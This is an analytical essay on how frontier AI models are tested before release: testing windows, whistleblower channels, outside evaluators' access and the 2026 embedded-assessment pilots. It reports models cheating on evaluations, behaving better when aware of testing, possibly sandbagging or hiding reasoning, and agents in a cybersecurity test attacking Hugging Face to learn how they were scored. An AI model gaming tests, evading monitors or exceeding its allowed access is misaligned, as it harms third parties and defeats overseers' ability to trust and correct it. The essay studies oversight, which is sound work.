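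So many signatures strongly suggest that OpenAI's staff weren't too frightened to express any opinion. But the letter asked a government to act, not their employer, and signing it disclosed nothing confidential. The number of signatories also protected them, since no company could easily dismiss hundreds of its researchers. An employee who thinks a particular model isn't ready has none of this protection, and usually can't explain their concerns without revealing test results.

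Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon's posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill.

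Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he wasn't on the staff who assess its risks. His resignation shows that a former employee can attack Anthropic in public, but we can learn little from it about the company's tests. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, which is perhaps better evidence of openness, because they could have lost their jobs.

Anthropic's written protections for staff are fairly detailed. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company let employees report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports now go to a second executive as well as the responsible scaling officer. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through the company's general policy on raising concerns, and commits the company to investigating.

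Both channels are mainly for breaches of the company's own rules, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed those rules has no breach to report. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and tell their directors about reports at least quarterly, so the quarterly updates that Anthropic's board receives may be partly due to the law. But the law doesn't list evaluators such as METR as recipients, and it probably wouldn't cover conversations like Korbak's.

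The companies have also differed over non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a former employer. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such a clause or broke it. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but promised in its policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed. The promise does not cover confidential information, so a former Anthropic researcher could say that a model was dangerous but would probably still need the company's permission to publish the test results that showed it.

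## Has the time for testing before release become shorter?

Outside experts worked on GPT-4 for roughly half a year before OpenAI released it in March 2023. For most models since late 2024 whose testing dates are public, outside testers have had one to four weeks, and in one case three working days. Most of the drop had happened by autumn 2024. Since then, testing periods at OpenAI have alternately lengthened and shortened, while the few known ones at Anthropic have all been short.

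A testing window is the most time a tester could have for testing. A tester who gets a model a week before launch may need two days to get the tests running, and the developer may want the findings two days before launch, which would leave three days for testing.

### The known windows

Most of the dates below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on system cards and testers' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The dates for GPT-5.6's private testers come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The testers include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

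| Model | Tester | First access | Release | Time before release | Final model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | August 2022, when recruiting began | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months at most | Unclear |
| GPT-4o | Outside experts | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks | Various snapshots |
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days | Unclear |
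| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | Unclear |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | Unclear | 5 December 2024 | Unclear | "A version of" it |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | About 20 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days | No, an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Unclear | 16 April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks of work (accounts differ) | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | Unclear |
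| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 days | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | 8 days of testing | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Unclear | 26 June 2026 (partners), 9 July (everyone) | Unclear | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | 3 June 2026 | As above | 23 or 36 days | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK institute, Apollo | Unclear | 3 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
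| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Unclear | 24 February 2025 | About a week of work | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days | No, an early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days, 8 of them testing | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | Unclear | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days of access | Unclear |
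| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days, with less time for testing | Two checkpoints |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | Unclear | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" of access | A February 2024 checkpoint |

METR's testing time at OpenAI has not steadily declined. METR got GPT-4.5 only a week before release, but had four weeks with GPT-5 that summer and about two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At Anthropic, the UK institute's testing time fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. But two models are too few to show a trend, and US government testers had about a week with each. Many other models had outside testers but no published dates, so the models in the table may not be typical.

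The last column matters because a model can improve between the tested snapshot and the release. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems unusual. For GPT-4.5, METR only had access to an earlier checkpoint. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two government institutes, wrote only that they had tested "a version of" o1.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the same year, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. Among the later models in the table, METR's window for GPT-5 was 20 business days, though the evaluation took only three weeks. The private firms' window for GPT-5.6 also reaches 20 business days, but only if counted to the general release. OpenAI had already given Sol to what R&D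 World called its "trusted partners" on 26 June, after 17 business days. This was under a government access process that OpenAI said shouldn't become the long-term default.

Testing dates would be most useful for Astra, because OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names the UK institute and Apollo as testers, but it is unclear when they got access. OpenAI's own staff had at least 27 days between the first public warning about Astra and its release. OpenAI also began to require alignment tests before its staff could use Astra models, and then a period of restricted use before more staff got access. Those tests come earlier than any in the table. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first and that ChatGPT subscribers would follow within days.

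### What testers told the press

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI safety staff had felt pressure to rush the company's new tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could meet a May launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter. The three stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

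A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a single week. He said that was long enough to finish them, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had done dry runs for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The spokesperson promised more time in future.

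The team and OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was a safeguard, but it meant that a bad result would change which version OpenAI launched, not the launch date.

GPT-4o also has one of the longest windows in the table, about ten weeks. Both figures can be right, because the outside experts worked on successive snapshots from early March, while OpenAI's own catastrophic-risk tests on the new version took a week. The experts' work continued until late June, six weeks after the launch, and OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) only on 8 August.

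The second account came from the Financial Times in April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), it cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for evaluations, with fewer resources than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," and contrasts the recent evaluation times with the six months that GPT-4 had.

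OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. If that is right, only GPT-4o's testing period, among the later ones in the table, would have been long enough to find them by the same methods.

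OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days after the story. METR had more than the "days" reported in the headlines to test them, but still called it "a relatively short time" and said it had tried only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps (quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the company's own results and put both models below the High danger level.

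Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may have had grievances. But OpenAI didn't dispute that the testing had been quick in either case, only that quick testing was worse.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Much less is known about testing windows at the other large developers. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only Google model on miclchen's list, which has none from xAI or Meta. Outsiders can more easily date the safety report that should accompany a release. Until that report appears, they can't check the tests, though a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or rushed.

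Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. Under Google's safety framework, bodies like these review the company's plan when a model reaches a danger threshold. It is unclear how long before a launch they see the test results.

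Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card (its version of a system card) until 16 April, and that first card was thin. Google said the release was still experimental, which is a weak defence for a model that anyone could use. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google did better when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a model card and a separate report on the most serious risks at the same time as the model.

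xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. By Grok 4.1, that November, xAI was publishing the card at launch.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. These were mainly reviews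 of new features in apps such as Instagram, so the plan doesn't show how Meta tests its most capable models.

There is still little public information for 2026. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* runs to September 2026 but doesn't include Astra or any model from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR says xAI has given it access. The list is incomplete, though, because it omits Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested before release according to *METR*, an online summary of that model's card.

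### Can automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI's defence of shorter testing windows is worth taking seriously, because computing power can replace calendar time in some kinds of testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. On 10,000 chips, that would take under three days. At first, the best jailbreak from the search let the model solve 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

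OpenAI also replays past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the last reply, to forecast how often the model will misbehave once people use it. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the forecast rates of forbidden content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method works best for common failures. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare ones, which are the focus of most catastrophic-risk testing.

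Testers can also build on earlier work. OpenAI released at least four numbered versions in the eleven months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, and the private firms that tested its safeguards had worked on many earlier launches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. A week of testing is more reasonable when a model differs only slightly from earlier ones.

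The same GPT-5.6 release also provides the best evidence against relying on automation. Even after the automated searching, and alongside more than a month of work by the private firms, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked before launch to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers could find a weakness quickly, but OpenAI needed more time to repair the whole class of weaknesses, and it released the model before anyone had shown that the repair was complete.

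Automation also helps little when someone has to invent a new test. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This is the clearest case in the record of a release going ahead without a result that a longer window might have produced. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for such decisions was "breaking down".

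A longer testing window doesn't guarantee a better measurement. METR tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating: about 11 hours if it counted as failure, 71 if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Running the same tasks for another month wouldn't have changed that. METR needed tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on, and preparing those takes time between releases rather than right before one.

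OpenAI's other answer is to keep testing after release. That works for a jailbreak that the company can block the next day, but less well for harm that can't be undone. It does nothing about risks from a model's earlier use inside the company. METR's January 2025 article "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment" made this last point. Some outside checks already come after launch. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and published the review five weeks after the model went on sale.

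### What data would settle it

Whether automation can make up for shorter testing depends on how much it speeds up the search and for what share of problems. If testers have a 10 per cent chance each day of finding each serious problem, they would find 52 per cent of the problems in 7 days (1 − 0.9⁷) and 95 per cent in 28 days. If automation raises the daily chance to 30 per cent, they would find 92 per cent in a week, nearly as many as in four weeks with the old method. But if automation speeds up the search for only half of the problems, they would find 72 per cent overall in a week.

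Developers could measure these rates by logging the day on which testers found each serious problem, how they found it, and which version of the model it was in. Short windows would be fine if most of the problems in long evaluations turned up in the first week, but not if many appeared in the third or fourth week, or after release. Testers would also need access to the same version after the normal cut-off, because otherwise the log would miss problems that take longer to find.

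Problems that nobody finds are harder to count, but two independent teams can estimate their number with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 10 problems, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 40 per cent of the first team's problems, so its 8 are probably about 40 per cent of the total, which would be about 20. Together the teams found 14, so about 6 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same automated tools, because they will tend to find and miss the same problems.

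An easier first step would be for every system card to say when each tester first got access, which version they tested, how many hours they worked and whether the model changed afterward and how. OpenAI gave a start date for the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 but not for METR, the UK institute, Apollo or SecureBio.

### What deadlines did to drug safety

Drug regulation provides a measured example of how time pressure affects safety decisions. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, initially twelve months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008).

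They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times, looking at what happened once patients were taking them.

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
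| Maker discontinues at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 1 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 5 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. In a letter to the journal, FDA staff also disputed some of the data. The researchers couldn't assign deadlines at random either. Difficult applications may take longest to review and also involve the most dangerous drugs, in which case some of the difference would have appeared without any deadline.

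The drugs approved just before a deadline often had more review time than those approved earlier, but they still did worse. If the deadlines caused this, the pressure to decide by a fixed date mattered more than the total length of the review. For AI, this suggests that two weeks of testing with a movable launch date could be safer than four weeks with a fixed one. The testing of GPT-4o looks more like the fixed-date case, since the company set the date and planned the party before it had the results.

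The comparison is limited because the FDA's deadlines bound a regulator that had no product to sell, while an AI company sets its own launch date and can delay it, but loses money by doing so. A similar study of AI releases would also have trouble finding outcomes to count. Drug withdrawals and black-box warnings are public, but a developer can quickly fix a model's safeguards without telling anyone they had failed.

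## What can outside evaluators see and publish?

In 2023 outside evaluators gave a model tasks and read its answers. By the end of 2026 some of them were working inside OpenAI, with access to training records and to models the company hadn't released. Their freedom to publish has grown more slowly, and no known contract lets an evaluator delay a release. An evaluator can affect a release only by telling others what it found, so its influence depends largely on who may read the findings and when.

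### Testing through an interface

The earliest entry on METR's list of its assessments, from March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later said that its early work with the companies was not an audit, that all of it was under confidentiality agreements, and that METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It particularly wanted to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public about anything alarming.

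An Anthropic employee argued online that there was no real audit because no outside organisation was yet able to carry one out. METR's side replied that its own capacity was a smaller obstacle than the companies' willingness to share access and information. The employee's argument has since weakened, as METR reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But METR also disclosed two security incidents that year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Even so, a company about to share an unreleased model has a fair reason to ask how well the evaluator can protect it.

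By 2025 access had improved. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), groups that tested GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks got versions with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought).

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with that article are much more restrictive. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish. The contract terms are confidential, as is anything an unreleased model produces, including the tester's own results. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One excerpt exempts results from a version that OpenAI has released to the general public, and lifts most confidentiality after two years.

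Under such terms, a tester who finds something alarming before a release can tell OpenAI but usually nobody else. By the time the tester can publish the finding, the model may already be on sale. The tester therefore depends on OpenAI's staff to take the warning seriously.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see what an attacker might achieve. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess the method instead. Over several weeks, their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The reviewers had no vote on the release, but their comments changed the evidence behind it. This was especially useful because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

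Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model with downloadable weights. METR assessed several Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. It could publish what it liked, but it couldn't start testing until the models were released.

### Checking a company's own argument

Anthropic gave METR a different job in 2025. Instead of testing a model from scratch, METR checked the company's written argument that its models were safe. The subject was sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the company shared:

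- the full report, without redactions, and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team
- sample data from its alignment tests
- the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell short of the next threshold for autonomous abilities
- answers to a checklist of assumptions on which the argument depended
- further answers in writing and in interviews with key employees, for instance on whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report

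METR couldn't publish the answers to the checklist, but Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the passages cut from the report. METR judged the cuts small and reasonable on balance. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. This helps readers, who can't judge a redacted passage themselves but can learn from someone who has read it whether it affects the conclusion. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted facts about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models, and Anthropic added some details to the public version.

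METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but disagreed with several points in its reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing the goal down, and that the tests might not reveal this. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might prefer to mislead researchers and wait for a better chance.

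METR's review led to changes in Anthropic's report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those were new, so METR had dropped more of the original issues than the totals suggest, and it credited the published report with addressing many of them. But METR finished the review on 28 October 2025, five months after Anthropic had released Opus 4, so the review improved Anthropic's argument for a decision the company had already made.

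Another problem with late reviews is that they can rely on evidence from the release itself. METR published its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after the model's release. It again received an unredacted report, and this time it worried mainly that Anthropic's alignment tests weren't sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

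So METR could not have given the same assurance before the release. If Anthropic had waited for METR's opinion, it would have received a more doubtful one while it could still have delayed the model or done more tests. A review after release can draw on more evidence, but it comes too late to inform the release decision.

Anthropic now gives this kind of access fairly regularly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examined the company's February 2026 argument about AI that does AI research. The evidence for the review included five passages cut from the public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

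### From one model to a whole company

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four companies. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

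The assessment covers companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for looking beyond a finished model. A model may notice that it is being tested, and a misaligned one could do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

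Periodic reports suit those risks well, but they give the evaluator less influence over any one release. Because the reports aren't tied to a launch, a company can read its private copy, agree with all of it and still release the next model on schedule.

METR also continued to test individual models. OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which still reported that the model cheated frequently. OpenAI evidently didn't use its approval to remove every unfavorable finding, but readers can't tell whether it removed any. Evaluators who expect an objection may also leave a sentence out of the draft.

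### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

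An outsider couldn't have worked this out by testing a released model. The attack happened inside OpenAI's development process, so an investigator needed records of the agents' actions and the reasoning behind them. On 28 July METR had set out the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require.

OpenAI probably had little to gain by keeping METR out. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so it couldn't treat the matter as internal, and few people would have trusted its account alone. In the theory of repeated delegation, an adviser gains influence when its word becomes more valuable to the principal. The incident made METR's word more valuable to OpenAI almost immediately, although METR had done nothing new to earn this.

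METR reported its findings before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so they were available in time for the release decision, but there is no public sign that METR had any formal part in it. Apollo concluded that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would host them too. Both described the access as similar to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's pledge to the alarm that followed the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's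 announcement of a similar programme.

Over the next three weeks, several organisations published their ideas of what this should mean:

- GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from 21 September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It wants evaluators to start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.
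- OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One of them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.
- Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from 30 September, proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that the whole idea may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

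It is reasonable for a developer to ask for time to fix a problem before evaluators publish a finding that would help attackers, and security researchers routinely give software companies that time. The request makes less sense for a finding such as "this model's tests are unreliable", which gives an attacker little. Delaying that finding mostly protects the developer, and the model could go on sale in the meantime.

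On 15 October Anthropic set out terms for six METR staff to work inside the company. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture. Payment can make an assessor reluctant to upset its client, but refusing payment doesn't make METR fully independent, because it still needs the company's invitation.

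A METR report from 5 November described how Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. NPR reported that this raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds better AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. It isn't clear whether METR's report affected that finding, but it gave outsiders a second source to compare with Anthropic's statement.

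### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He found the claim about the accord plausible, but thought OpenAI was retreating from a much stronger promise. He was still glad that it had picked credible evaluators and was going ahead when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

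The table compares three of the pilots with two earlier arrangements. Most details come from OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Duration | What is open | Who sets the questions | Redaction | May it describe its limits? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts with testers (2025) | Varies | Versions meant for release; more where OpenAI thinks a test needs it | Testers use their own methods within an agreed risk area | OpenAI must approve publications in writing | The contract terms are confidential | OpenAI offers payment; some testers decline |
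| METR's review for Anthropic (2025) | Several rounds of drafts | Full report, internal evidence, interviews | Anthropic's report supplies the claims; METR asks follow-up questions | Anthropic cuts its own report; METR comments on the cuts | Yes | METR takes no payment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four set claims about whether models subvert control | OpenAI may ask to cut confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes | Unclear |
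| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, within that run | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Transluce, within OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI may ask to cut non-public material; no published results on internal-only models | Yes | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

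Goodfire will analyse the inside of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is harder to compare with the rest because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It could still make models safer, but a company whose main task is to help the developer's researchers isn't in a strong position to judge them in public.

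For Apollo and Transluce, the biggest improvement over the 2025 contracts is in what they can publish. OpenAI used to have the right to approve the whole text, but now it can instead ask for confidential material to be removed. The evaluators can explain how the removals affect their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the deal. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI approved or refused.

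OpenAI can still remove the evidence for a conclusion. If Apollo wrote that training had rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers, and OpenAI removed the examples as confidential, readers would have to decide whether to trust Apollo or OpenAI without seeing those examples.

Access to employees is the most sensitive point. OpenAI has a list of staff who may talk to Apollo. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

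Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". This seems right, because an evaluator can request a document only if it knows or suspects the document exists, and a worried employee is often the person who can point to it.

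OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

There are reasonable arguments for a list. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that was partly about what staff could tell METR and other outsiders, and a list at least makes clear who may speak. METR also works inside Anthropic, so unrestricted access would give it the secrets of two direct competitors. An ordinary employee can read internal messages because the company controls what that employee publishes, so an evaluator with the same access and a right to publish would have more freedom than any employee. "Employee-like"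 may have been a poor description of the access any company would accept. But OpenAI's chief executive chose to promise it, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable.

### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo seems to have accepted a limited pilot in the hope of something better, then found the pilot even more limited than expected.

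OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence OpenAI's decisions while the two sides were still talking.

Chen is right that access was supposed to come in stages. OpenAI's announcement described two, but the first was already supposed to include several models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had announced even for the first stage. OpenAI could reply that the announcement promised only "selected" models, which left it largely free to choose which ones to share.

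The scope matters because Apollo is supposed to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert control, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Access to part of one model's training might be enough to check the first claim for that model, but it can't show what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale also judged the access insufficient for assessing these claims.

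To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI's models have a serious problem of this kind, and that Apollo would have a 60 per cent chance of finding it with full access. If Apollo looked everywhere and found nothing, the chance of a hidden problem would fall to about 9 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.88). If Apollo could look in only a quarter of the places where the problem might be, its chance of finding the problem would drop to 15 per cent, and a clean result would lower the risk only to about 17.5 per cent (0.17 ÷ 0.97). Readers who assumed that Apollo had seen everything would then think the risk was roughly half as large as it was.

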